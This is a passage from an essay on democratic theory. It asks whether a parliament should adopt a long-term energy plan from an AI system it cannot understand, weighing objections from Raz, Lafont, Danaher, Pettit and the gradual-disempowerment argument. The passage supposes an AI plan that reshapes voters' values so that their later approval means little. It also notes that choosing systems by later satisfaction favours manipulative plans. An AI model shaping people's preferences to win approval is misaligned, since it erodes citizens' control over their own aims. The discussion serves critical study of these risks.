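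Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure any loss of influence. Oil states are also an imperfect guide, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and resisting. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social disruption before it arrives.

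Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. In the energy case, an opposition party could campaign to repeal the plan and win, which would be a real safeguard before year six. Later, the new government might need help from the system that produced the plan to dismantle it.

Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, worries about the habit of deferring more than about any single decision. Citizens already leave most decisions to officials, and officials may come to leave theirs to software. The Dutch government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits and falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021, which suggests that ordinary politics can still punish such failures, though too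 late for many of the families. Sorota adds that a decision can be fully explained and still be imposed. If so, a household that opposed the energy plan would need a way to contest it even if a breakthrough made the plan comprehensible.

### Changing the case

If the plan ran for two years instead of twenty, the system's record would be much better evidence about it, and members could compare the results with the forecasts before renewing it. Raz's defence would then be fairly strong. Lafont's objection would weaken too, because a series of short plans would show which groups the system's trade-offs tend to favour. Danaher's objection would remain, since people would still live under rules they could not comprehend. A shorter horizon also does little to answer *Gradual Disempowerment*, because ten short plans could produce the same outcome as one long plan without any single vote alarming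 people. And some good plans need more than two years, such as those that involve building reactors.

Rival systems would help in other ways. Rost considers only a single system and leaves open whether several with different aims could check one another. If a competitor could follow the plan and parliament could turn to it for repairs, no developer would have the kind of power over parliament that Pettit's theory condemns. Each party could also instruct its own system, which would give it some reason to expect advice that matches its values, as Lafont requires. But adding systems would not make their plans easier for people to understand, so it does little to answer Danaher's objection.

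Members can accept more risk if they can abandon a failing plan before it does most of its damage. Suppose they see an 80% chance that the plan succeeds, with a gain of 100, and a 20% chance that it fails, with a loss of 500. The expected result is 80 − 100 = −20, so they should refuse. If they could abandon a failing plan after losing only 100, the expected result would be 80 − 20 = 60. That assumes they recognise every failure in time. If they recognise only half, the expected result falls to 20, and if they recognise fewer than a quarter, it is negative and they should refuse.

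An exit therefore weakens Pettit's and Rost's objections only as far as people can still judge the results for themselves. It does not satisfy Lafont, who holds that the power to revoke a decision does not amount to self-government. Even so, an exit might be well worth the money it takes to keep a few gas stations working after year six.

A plan that changes voters' values causes more trouble for its defenders than for its critics. Suppose the system forecasts that after years of high winter prices, people will live in smaller homes, prefer cooler rooms and consider large warm houses wasteful. It also forecasts that by year twenty, 80% will be glad that parliament voted Yes. Raz's test refers to the reasons people already have, but someone who wants a large warm house now will have different reasons after her preferences change. In Christiano's division of labour, citizens choose the aims,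 but here the plan meant to achieve those aims would change them. Later approval would normally be some evidence that the plan was good, but in this case it might show only that the forecast about opinion was right.

Most large policies change people's values to some extent. Motorways encouraged people to want houses in the suburbs, and Stockholm's voters came to support a congestion charge that most had opposed. This is more dangerous if the ministry selects AI systems by how satisfied voters are later, because that favours plans that make voters easier to satisfy. Members could ask for the system's forecasts of public opinion as well as prices. Before they vote, they could also write down what would count as success by their current values.
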